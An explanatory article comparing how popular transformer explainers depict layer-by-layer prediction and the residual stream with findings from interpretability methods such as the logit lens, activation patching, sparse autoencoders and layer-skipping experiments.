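# How popular explainers depict layer-by-layer prediction in transformers, compared with traced findings

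## A forward pass, and how researchers trace one

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. A chatbot's software picks one continuation according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Almost all current large language models are transformers, a neural network design from a 2017 Google paper. A transformer consists mostly of a stack of layers, with text going in at the bottom and probabilities coming out at the top.

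What a transformer does between input and output is hard to see because its layers pass along only long lists of numbers. Many people learned about it from an explainer, meaning a video, article, diagram or interactive page that teaches non-researchers how transformers work. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that walkthroughs such as the videos of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown have reached millions of non-experts. An explainer has to show something happening in the layers, and often it shows a made-up illustration. A traced finding, by contrast, is a result that researchers obtained by reading or changing the internal states of a trained model. Checking an illustration against a traced finding takes some knowledge of what a model computes in a single run and what researchers can conclude from examining or changing its internal states.

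### One run of GPT-3

A forward pass is a single run of a model, from input text to output probabilities. Explainers tend to use the sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, because OpenAI published them.

The pass starts from tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the example of "cleverest", which is split into the three tokens "cle", "ve" and "rest". GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its embedding matrix holds a column of 12,288 numbers for each one, or about 618 million numbers in all. The model first copies the column for each token in the input and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At this point the vector for "quill" does not depend on whether the text is about hedgehogs or pens.

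The vectors then go through 96 layers. A layer (many sources call it a block) is one attention step followed by one MLP step.

Attention moves information between positions. Each GPT-3 layer has 96 attention heads that run in parallel and do the same kind of calculation, each with its own trained matrices. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by two others to get a key and a value for each position. A position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. (In the worked example in *The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018), keys have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8.) The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the sum of the values, each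 multiplied by its weight. One more matrix combines the outputs of all the heads into a single vector of 12,288 numbers.

Later positions get an attention weight of zero. Alammar's *The Illustrated GPT-2* (2019) shows this with the sentence "robot must obey orders". At "must", the example head puts 48% of its weight on "robot", 52% on "must" itself and none on "obey" or "orders".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 49,152 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each to get the outputs of the layer's neurons, and multiplies those outputs by a second matrix to get back to 12,288 numbers. Lee and Trott calculate in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* that the two matrices contain 1.2 billion weights per layer, or 116 billion across 96 layers, which is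 almost two-thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion.

Neither step replaces the vector that it received. Each adds its output to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after l layers, a(l) is the output of the next layer's attention step at that position, and m(l) is the output of that layer's MLP, which takes h(l) + a(l) as input. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-3, the final vector, h(96), is the original embedding plus 192 added vectors, two per layer. Both steps read a rescaled, or normalised, copy of the vector, so normalisation doesn't change h itself. In the 2017 design that Alammar draws, normalisation comes after each addition and rescales the sum, so the equation fits the GPT models more exactly than it fits his diagram.

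After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which Sanderson and Sun label W_U. Multiplying it by the normalised final vector gives 50,257 scores, or logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(t) is the logit of token t, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature". A high temperature flattens the distribution, and as T falls towards zero all the probability goes to the top token. If the text mentions Harry Potter and ends in "least favorite professor", a well-trained model should give "Snape" a high probability.

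The unembedding applies at every input position, so a prompt that fills GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens yields 2,048 predictions, each for the token that follows its position. Text generation needs only the last one. Sanderson and Sun explain that the others make training more efficient, because every position in a training text can serve as a prediction exercise at once. Having a prediction at every position was one of the things that confused thirteen philosophy graduate students in a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues. It matters for reading the experiments below because a state in the middle of a sentence belongs to a position with its own next token. Since no position attends to later ones, adding a new token leaves the states at earlier positions unchanged, so software can store their keys and values and reuse them.

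### What a "prediction at layer 12" is

The forward pass produces a prediction only after layer 96. Layer 12 passes layer 13 a list of 12,288 numbers for each position, none of which is the score of a word. A reported "prediction at layer 12" comes from an extra calculation on h(12), outside the forward pass.

The explainers differ in how clearly they show that a transformer makes its prediction only after the last layer. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, correctly describe the vectors passing through many rounds of attention and feed-forward operations before one final function is applied to the last vector. Alammar likewise brings in the vocabulary only after the top block has finished. Lee and Trott, however, say that the feed-forward step in every layer "tries to predict the next word". This description has some basis, since some experiments do find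 next-word candidates in the middle layers. But it presents a researcher's interpretation as something the model does, and could easily lead a reader to believe that a transformer makes 96 guesses and outputs the last.

How good such readings are is an empirical matter. It depends on the method, and the methods differ a lot in what they license.

### Reading a state

The simplest way to get a prediction out of a middle layer is to pretend that it was the last one. This is the logit lens. It takes the state after layer l and puts it through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

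p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

At l = 96 this is the model's actual output. The calculation is also possible at lower layers because every layer adds to the same vector, so h(12) has the same dimension as h(96) and the same matrix can multiply it. The result may not make sense, however, because training rewards only the final output and doesn't require the lower layers to hold information in a form that the unembedding can translate.

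One of the philosophy students in the workshop, who was looking for gender stereotypes, gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and examined its layers with the logit lens. Several middle layers ranked "steward" high, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The result is suggestive, but the student was unsure what general conclusion it could support. It shows that the states in those middle layers point to some extent in the direction that the unembedding associates with "steward", but it doesn't show whether any later layer used that information.

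Lincroft and colleagues state the limits in both directions: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that later layers do rely on may never show up among the top tokens. (Researchers have built corrected versions, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, partly because the plain one misreads some models.)

The same limit applies to an older technique, the probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's states. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what network states contain. It adds that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a state.

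A vector of 12,288 numbers can hold a lot of information that doesn't affect the output. For example, a probe might recover the length of the sentence from it with high accuracy even if every later layer computed the same thing for long and short sentences. The probe would show that the information is present, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes.

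### Changing a state

Ablation is the crude way to do that. The experimenter removes a component, for instance by setting the output m(l) of one MLP to zero or to its average over many texts, and runs the rest of the forward pass as usual. Lee and Trott describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers at Brown University disabled a single MLP step in a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and the model stopped naming Warsaw as the capital of Poland.

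If removing a component makes the answer disappear, the model needed that component for that prompt, but the component doesn't necessarily hold the answer. A later component may depend on its output, or removing it may leave a state unlike any the later layers received in training. If removing it changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may do the same job.

Activation patching is more delicate, since it swaps in a state that the model really produced. (An activation is the vector at a given layer and position.) Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two landmarks, and the experiment takes three forward passes:

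1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the states. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position replace the state with the one saved from the source run. Let the remaining layers compute as normal, and look at the prediction.

If the third run gives "Paris", the transplanted state was sufficient to produce the source answer in the target's context. If it still gives "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else at that depth. Results in between are common, so researchers usually work with a score. Let d be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the effect that a patch carries over is

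(d in the patched run − d in the target run) / (d in the source run − d in the target run)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it carried over the whole difference.

A single successful patch can be trivial. The prediction depends only on the final position's vector after the last layer, so patching that vector always transfers the answer. Patching the landmark's position after the last layer can never affect the answer, because no attention step remains to carry information to the end of the sentence. The informative results come from the depths where patching the landmark's position stops working and patching the final position starts to work, so researchers sweep over layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. Choosing the pairs also requires care, because "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the experimenter has to decide which of them corresponds to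 "Tower".

PatchLens, the browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built, puts the logit lens and patching on one screen, and their main example shows that the two can give different results. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower". But when a user drags that state onto the corresponding cell of "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris". "France" is also an odd candidate for the word after "The Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the lens picked up something about the tower there rather than a guess at the next word.

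A patch moves all the numbers in the state at once, and with them everything the state held about the Eiffel Tower. So even a clean patch cannot show on its own whether the state already held "Paris" or only the identity of the landmark, leaving later layers to supply the city. The lens reading gives some support to the first possibility.

### Splitting a state into features

To say which part of a state matters, researchers try to break it into pieces. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space that stands for some property of the text, and the idea is to write a state as a sum of a few of them:

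h(l) ≈ b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a large dictionary, and each f says how strongly that direction is active. For any one state nearly all the f's should be zero. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns the dictionary by trying to rebuild the model's states from few active directions. The dictionary can hold more directions than the state has dimensions, on the assumption that the model packs features in with slight overlaps (superposition). By mid-2024, Barez and colleagues report, the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

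The sum only approximates the state, and the features' names come from people or other language models, who look at the texts that activate a direction and describe what those texts have in common. The survey lists known failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training. Labelling a feature "France" is therefore an interpretation, much like a logit-lens result, until someone raises or lowers its f and the output shifts accordingly. With enough such interventions, researchers can connect components into a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Attribution graphs, a recent way of drawing circuits, use features as their nodes.

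### The explainers

The explainers in the table below are among the best known, and their internal content ranges from invented to measured.

| Explainer | Author and date | Form | Model shown | Internal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer chapters of 3Blue1Brown | Sanderson and Sun, 2024 | Videos with text versions | GPT-3, by its sizes | Mostly invented; some demonstrations use a real word-vector model |
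| *Large language models, explained…* | Lee and Trott, 2023 | Article | GPT-3, by its sizes; GPT-2 in the research it retells | An invented diagram, then traced findings |
| *The Illustrated Transformer* | Alammar, 2018 | Illustrated article | Translation model with six encoders and six decoders | Mostly schematic |
| *The Illustrated GPT-2* | Alammar, 2019 | Illustrated article | GPT-2 | Mostly schematic |
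| LLM Visualization | Bycroft, 2023 | Interactive 3D page | A tiny GPT that sorts letters | Real numbers |
| Transformer Explainer | Cho and colleagues, 2026 | Browser tool | GPT-2, running live | Real numbers |
| Public account of tracing work | Anthropic, 2025 | Articles | Claude | Traced findings, retold |

Several writers acknowledge where their explainers are invented or simplified. Lee and Trott call the model in their main diagram "purely hypothetical" and advise readers not to take its details too seriously. Alammar ends the first part of his GPT-2 guide with a list of oversimplifications, including that he treats words and tokens as the same thing and says little about normalisation. Sanderson tested a textbook example on a real model, in which subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" should give the vector for "queen". The result was some way from "queen",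 though family relations worked better. That simple model gives each word a single fixed vector, so the test bears on the embedding step, not on the 96 layers.

An explainer can also show a model's real values without presenting a traced finding. Bycroft describes his page as showing the algorithm down to every addition and multiplication, and it does. But the network it shows has only about 85,000 parameters and, according to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024), puts six letters into alphabetical order. *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects* adds that the letters are only ever A, B and C. A viewer therefore can't learn from these values what a layer does with an English sentence.

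*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs a working GPT-2 in the browser, and more than 490,000 people have used it. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because its architecture resembles that of GPT-4 and later systems. A user can type a sentence and see the attention weights and output probabilities that GPT-2 computes for it. These are measurements of a working language model, but they do not show which attention weights mattered for the prediction, because the user cannot remove one and rerun the model.

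## The residual stream as a shared scratch space

Lee and Trott compare the 12,288 numbers in each GPT-3 vector to a "scratch space" in which the model writes notes to itself about a word. Earlier layers write the notes, and later layers can read and change them. In their example of a 1,000-word story, the vector for "John" by layer 60 might hold the equivalent of a long parenthetical note giving his sex, his wife's name, his home state, his current location and the fact that he has lost his wallet.

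The 3Blue1Brown chapters describe the same mechanism without the notes analogy. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains that in each attention step, every head produces a proposed change for every position, and the model adds all these changes to the vector already there. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) describes the MLP in the same way, with its result added to the vector that flowed in. Sanderson and Sun's overview chapter gives the example of a vector that started out as "king" and, after enough of these additions, might point towards a Scottish king who murdered his predecessor.

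This picture survives comparison with real models better than most, largely because it is hardly a simplification. The addition is part of the architecture.

### The research version

The term "residual stream" comes from the Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), though networks that add each layer's output to a running vector are older. The paper describes the stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix and writes by adding a vector back. The paper also likens the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, which is close to the scratch space that Lee and Trott described two years later.

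A diagram of stacked boxes makes it easy to miss that layers don't have to be neighbours to communicate. Layer 12 passes its vector to layer 13, but what layer 12 added is still in the sum at layer 90 unless something has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which describe how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote.

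The sum in the residual stream can be split into much smaller parts than layer outputs. Textbook descriptions join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding the results gives exactly the same numbers, so each head adds its own vector independently. GPT-3's final vector is therefore the embedding plus 9,216 head outputs and 96 MLP outputs. Each MLP output is itself a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activity, plus a constant vector.

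Elhage and colleagues worked out their detailed circuits on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they say they had much less success with MLPs. These limits would seriously weaken a claim about what large models have learned, but they matter little for the additive structure, which anyone can see in the code of a large model.

### Adding up a prediction

Writing out the update rule for all 96 layers gives

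h(96) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(95) + m(95)

where h(0) is the embedding. Let w(t) be the row of the unembedding that belongs to token t. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the token's score is the dot product w(t) · h(96), and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products:

z(t) = w(t)·h(0) + w(t)·a(0) + w(t)·m(0) + …

So every component makes its own contribution, positive or negative, to the score of every word in the vocabulary.

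In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a prompt asks for the capital of Poland, and only three components affect the scores of "Poland" and "Warsaw".

| Component | Adds to "Poland" | Adds to "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head that copies from the question | +3 | +1 |
| MLP that turns countries into capitals | −1 | +4 |
| Later attention head | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

"Warsaw" finishes one point ahead of "Poland". If these were the only two words, softmax would give "Warsaw" a probability of 73%. "Poland" leads 3 to 1 after the first component, then "Warsaw" leads 5 to 2 after the second and 4 to 3 after the last. No single component determined the output, and the last one moved the scores towards the wrong answer without changing the result. Without the MLP's row, "Poland" would lead 4 to 0 and get 98%.

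But striking out a row is not the same as ablating the component. The later head calculates its output from a stream that already contains the MLP's contribution, so without that MLP it might add something quite different. The sum is exact for one forward pass but can't be used to predict the result of another. It also misses indirect effects, since a head whose output favours neither word can still be essential if it brings in information that the MLP uses.

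The equation also holds exactly for a transformer with random weights, so we can't infer from the final state being a sum whether any of its terms means something. The parenthesis about John is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### What normalisation does to the sum

Sanderson and Sun say that they skip the normalisation steps, which hold a trivial share of the parameters. However, these steps have a more significant effect on the sum.

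Suppose the stream in the example has just three entries. The unembedding reads the first as the score of "Poland" and the second as the score of "Warsaw", and ignores the third. The final vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Suppose also that normalisation rescales every vector to length 5, so this one doesn't change. If a fourth component then adds 12 to the third entry, the vector becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and normalisation multiplies every entry by 5/13. The scores fall to about 1.15 and 1.54, and the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 73% to about 60%. The fourth component has made the model less certain by changing only an entry that the unembedding ignores.

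Dividing all scores by the same positive number can't change which word ranks highest. In the middle of the network the effects are harder to follow, because attention weights and neurons respond nonlinearly to the rescaled vector. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their main analysis. In an appendix they show that most of it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scaling factor that changes from one vector to the next. They note that, as a result, contributions that pass through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare.

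All this holds for models that normalise a copy of the stream, as GPT-3 and nearly all recent models do. The 2017 design rescales the sum itself, so later layers repeatedly rescale early contributions. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), the older design limits the stream's size but can weaken the training signal, while the newer one is easier to train but lets the stream grow without limit.

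### The stream grows

As the stream grows, a write of the same size makes up a smaller share of it. If every component wrote a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to all the others, the stream would have length 2 after four writes and length 10 after a hundred. The next write would be half as long as the stream in the first case and a tenth as long in the second. Since the next layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, it would receive the later write at a fifth of the strength of the earlier one.

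Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Training could in principle compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

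The measurements come from only ten grade-school mathematics problems, although the researchers report their main results for other Llama and Qwen models too. A small ratio also doesn't make a layer dispensable. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time, the late ones were as important for the output as the early ones. This makes sense because the final normalisation divides every contribution to the sum by the same number. An early and a late write of equal length can therefore move the final scores equally far, though only the early write can influence the layers in between.

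### Crowded pages, one per token

The term "scratch space" suggests blank paper, which is partly apt. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of models with wide residual streams are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space for other uses.

But the stream has limited room for the many components that write to it. By the middle of GPT-3, 48 MLPs with 49,152 neurons each have written to a vector of 12,288 numbers, or 192 neurons for every dimension, so their outputs have to overlap. Components also can't read everything in the stream. A GPT-3 head, for example, copies information through only 128 dimensions, about 1% of the stream's width. Two heads can write into separate subspaces and never interact. More recent experiments suggest that only a small part of the stream works as a general workspace.

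Each note is a direction in the vector space, usually spread over many entries, rather than a value in a fixed slot for something like gender or location. Ignoring some details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads or writes it, and get a model that behaves the same but has entirely different entries.

Information stays in its subspace until some component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues found what they called hints of this kind of deletion in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in attention heads that attend to the current token and appear to cancel part of it. Csordás and colleagues have since found whole layers whose output tends to oppose what is already in the residual stream.

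Each token has its own scratch space, so a 1,000-word story has more than a thousand residual streams, and only attention heads carry information between them. Lee and Trott allow for this when they say that some facts about John may sit in the vectors for "Cheryl", "Boise" or "wallet". But information moves only forwards through the text, so the vector for the first "John" can't record that he loses his wallet on page three. Only a "John" that appears after the loss could hold the full description in their parenthesis. The last position is the only one that needs all the information used to predict the next word, and it needs it only by the end of the pass. Sanderson and Sun illustrate this with a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". Whatever identifies the murderer has to reach the vector for "was" before the unembedding turns that vector into a prediction.

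### Numbers that aren't notes

Some values in the residual stream don't represent the text. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported that many language models have a handful of enormous entries, which they called massive activations. These are in some cases 100,000 times larger than other entries and keep nearly the same value whatever the input. The model depends on them as constants, and attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. A common explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so when a head has nothing useful to copy, its weight goes to tokens where it does no harm.

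Such an entry is a more extreme version of the 12 in the example above. It can account for most of the vector's length, and so largely determine the rescaling, while giving later layers no information about the sentence. A plot of the residual stream by size will mostly show these entries. Attention sinks, in which attention piles up on a few tokens, were still a problem in September 2026, when *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examined newer designs for them.

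### Models with more than one stream

*Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot AI's Kimi team, still describes the plain additive stream with normalised copies as standard for modern language models. Some recent models have replaced it, though, and the explainers' picture needs amending for those models.

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, widen the stream into several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the update for one position as

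X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

X is a stack of n vectors, called streams, instead of one. The row A combines the streams into a single input for the layer F, the column C sets how strongly each stream receives the layer's output, and the n × n grid B mixes the streams with one another. The model computes A, B and C partly from the current state. With n = 1 and A, B and C all equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual stream. According to *mHC-lite* (2026), the original work reported faster training with little extra computation.

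The weak point is B, because its effect compounds across layers. If it stretched the state by 10% per layer, the state would be about 300 times too large after 60 layers, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in deep stacks. *mHC* (2025) introduced DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Mixing can then move content between streams but cannot amplify it.

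The constraint also preserves much of the old picture. Because the columns of B add up to 1, mixing leaves the total of the n streams unchanged, so the total is still the starting state plus every layer's output, except that each output now has a weight that depends on the text. The equality is approximate in practice, since DeepSeek enforces the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling. There is no longer a single vector "after layer 12", so a logit lens for such a model first needs a rule for combining the streams.

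DeepSeek uses this design in two V4 preview models whose weights it has released, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and one with 284 billion. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a related design with four branches and no mixing between them. A comparison with an otherwise identical model showed how the additional width was used: one branch preserved early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three served mostly nearby layers.

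Moonshot's attention residuals depart further from the scratch space. The Kimi team's complaint about the ordinary stream is the growth described above, which dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design a layer doesn't read a running total. It gets its own weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes as

input(l) = α(l,0)·e + α(l,1)·δ(1) + … + α(l,l−1)·δ(l−1)

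Here e is the embedding, each δ is the output of an earlier step, and the α's are positive weights that add up to 1. The model computes these weights by taking the dot product of a learned query vector for step l with a normalised copy of each earlier output, then applying softmax. In an ordinary residual stream, every weight would be 1. With attention residuals, step 80 can give most of its weight to step 3 while step 81 gives it almost none, so the steps no longer all read from the same running sum.

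A layer has the widest choice when it can access every earlier output, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, but the model then has to keep all those outputs in memory. The practical version therefore adds outputs in the ordinary way within a block of layers and applies the weights only between blocks. The large experiments used about eight blocks, according to Sebastian Raschka's *attention residuals*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of four transformer layers. It is hard to know how common these designs are among closed models, because their developers rarely publish such details.

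The α's, or routing weights, do not on their own establish which layer uses which. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared two models that both displayed such weights. One was an ordinary transformer wrapped in a routing scheme that favoured recent layers, and its weights simply reproduced the wrapper's formula. The other had trained with block attention residuals from the start, and masking groups of sources in it revealed three localised patterns that affected its behaviour. It took an intervention to tell which weights reflected something the model had learned.

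## Interactive tools that open one block and collapse the rest

Even a small language model has a dozen layers, and an explainer has to fit them on one page or screen. Explainers usually show one layer in detail and the others as repeats of it.

Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that runs the smallest GPT-2 live, has the most elaborate version of this design. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. When a learner types a sentence and presses the generate button, each token's vector moves from left to right as a coloured band, with its width showing how many entries the vector has. The band splits into queries, keys and values, passes through one attention head, rejoins, and then widens and narrows in the MLP. Fading bands represent the other layers. Candidates for the next token appear only at the end, with their probabilities.

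The screen shows one layer out of 12 and one head out of 144 at a time. Cho and colleagues chose this to avoid overloading beginners. Their first release offered only the first head of the first layer, and instructors told them that the idea of many heads and layers remained abstract. The current version has buttons for paging through the rest. One layer folds up as the next unfolds, and the heads cycle like a stack of cards.

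Clicking on a step opens its arithmetic. The attention view calculates the weights one step at a time, and the learner can point at any cell to read its value. The probability view does the same for the conversion of logits to probabilities, and also shows how the tool filters out unlikely tokens. This view uses only the vector that leaves the last layer, so the tool never implies that layer 5 produces its own prediction.

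The residual stream gets much less space. Residual connections appear as lines, which turn into moving dashes when the learner points at them. Cho and colleagues class them with normalisation as supporting mechanisms. A learner who follows only the broad bands could easily think that each layer replaces the vector it receives, when the layer adds to that vector.

Alammar's guides also open one block and collapse the rest, but in static drawings of stacked boxes. Bycroft's LLM Visualization instead lays out its whole tiny model in 3D. The learner can zoom in anywhere, but the input is fixed. Cho and colleagues worry that so much detail at once may overwhelm beginners.

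### What a repeated box gets right

The repeated box accurately depicts the architecture. Every layer of a standard GPT-2 performs the same operations in the same order. Each layer takes in and puts out vectors of 768 numbers, which is why layers can be stacked. A programmer writes the code for one layer and runs it 12 times, with different weights each time.

The drawing leaves out the weights. Two layers with the same structure but different weights can compute very different things, just as two spreadsheets with the same layout can hold different formulas. But a reader who sees a row of identical boxes could reasonably conclude that each layer does a bit more of whatever the first one did. The tool's designers don't believe this, and their paper repeats the common view that earlier layers capture low-level features and later ones more abstract meaning.

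### Skipping, shuffling and copying layers

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tests how interchangeable layers are by changing which ones a trained model runs, and in what order. It compares the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who each receive a canvas and either add a few strokes or pass it on. If the painters share a style, the picture should survive when one is missing or two swap places. If they all paint the same thing, any one of them could replace the others.

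Their main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 202 million parameters each, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't predict the next word. They checked some results on the larger Llama 2 models and on Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They tested Llama 2 on answering science exam questions (ARC), choosing sensible continuations of everyday scenes (HellaSwag), working out what an ambiguous word refers to (WinoGrande), solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and predicting words that depend on a long passage (LAMBADA). The researchers didn't retrain the models to adjust to the changes, though the standard test procedure for BERT includes some training.

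The mildest test skipped one layer or swapped it with its neighbour. Later layers then received a stream that lacked the skipped layer's contribution or had the two neighbours' contributions added in the wrong order. On LAMBADA, skipping one of the first layers of Llama 2 7B caused a catastrophic drop in performance, but skipping a middle layer did little harm. Swapping neighbours had similar effects, and the last few layers were also sensitive.

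The states divide in roughly the same places. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between states at different layers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, they found separate groups for layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the many middle layers, and the final layer or two.

They then changed a whole stretch of middle layers at once and ran the outer layers as normal. For Llama 2 7B, the median score across the benchmarks gives this ranking:

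| Damage | Change to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Least | Run them in parallel on the same input, average the results, and feed the average back in, three times in all |
| | Run them in a random order |
| | Run them in reverse order |
| | Run them in parallel once |
| | Skip them |
| Most | Replace them all with copies of the centre layer |

The bottom row shows that the middle layers don't all compute the same function. If they did, replacing them with copies of one would change nothing, but the scores quickly fell to the level of random guessing, much worse than with no middle layers at all. The test can't measure how much the layers differ, because repeating a layer also compounds its effect. A layer that runs ten times may add a similar vector each time, which pushes the stream into states the later layers never encountered in training. Sun and colleagues saw this drift in the model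 with copied layers and liken it to a painter who paints wheels over and over on the same canvas.

The parallel rows need some arithmetic. Write F(l) for everything that layer l adds to the stream. In a normal run, each layer adds its F to a stream that already contains the earlier ones. In the parallel run, M layers all read the same state h, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs:

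average = h + (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(M)) / M

Averaging ten parallel layers therefore shrinks each contribution to a tenth of its size. Each time the average is fed back in, it adds another tenth, so restoring the original strength would take about ten rounds. The researchers did find that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, as the wheel painter has to see a car first. Both effects could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

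The order of the layers mattered more for some tasks than for others. Scores on ARC and GSM8K fell fastest under most of the changes, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. On one GSM8K problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, a version of Llama 2 7B with a few layers running in parallel set up the right calculations but got the answers wrong. It gave 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142, where the intact model correctly gave $49.50 and $126. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that arithmetic needs a sequence of steps within a single forward pass, each using the previous result.

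The middle layers still contribute to performance. The paper describes most of these results as "graceful degradation", and the damage grew as the changes covered more layers. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, particularly to changes in order.

### The same tests on newer models

More recent work finds the same division into sensitive and tolerant layers, but with different boundaries. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing or repeating each contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Accuracy was measured on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. It collapsed when a block that straddled layer 6 was either removed or repeated. Beyond layer 25, removing a block had roughly no effect. Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy.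 This seems to contradict the result with copies of the centre layer, but here the model ran a short sequence of different layers one extra time, without replacing any layer with a copy of another.

The researchers stress that the result comes from one model and one benchmark. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a layer can change the probabilities without changing which answer ranks highest.

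Another approach is to search for a good sequence of layers for each question, as *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) did with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The successful sequences almost never left out the earliest layers. Smaller models mostly skipped layers in a narrow middle region, while larger ones skipped layers across the middle and late regions.

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated a later version of this search on six models and found that skipping or repeating layers could fix many wrong answers. However, the search can only be run when the correct answer is already known, because a layer sequence counts as a success if it produces that answer, and some successes on multiple-choice questions are bound to be luck. The fixes were also brittle, since undoing a single change usually brought the error back. When the researchers trained a small network to predict a good sequence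 in advance, its top prediction in their main setup was the ordinary layer order on every model. Other sequences can often produce the right answer, but the researchers could not reliably pick a better one beforehand.

Which layers a model can skip also seems to depend on its training. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds rather than writing from left to right. Its skippable layers were concentrated in the first 40–60% of the network. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score if those layers were spread out, but only 40% if the method was allowed to skip neighbouring layers.

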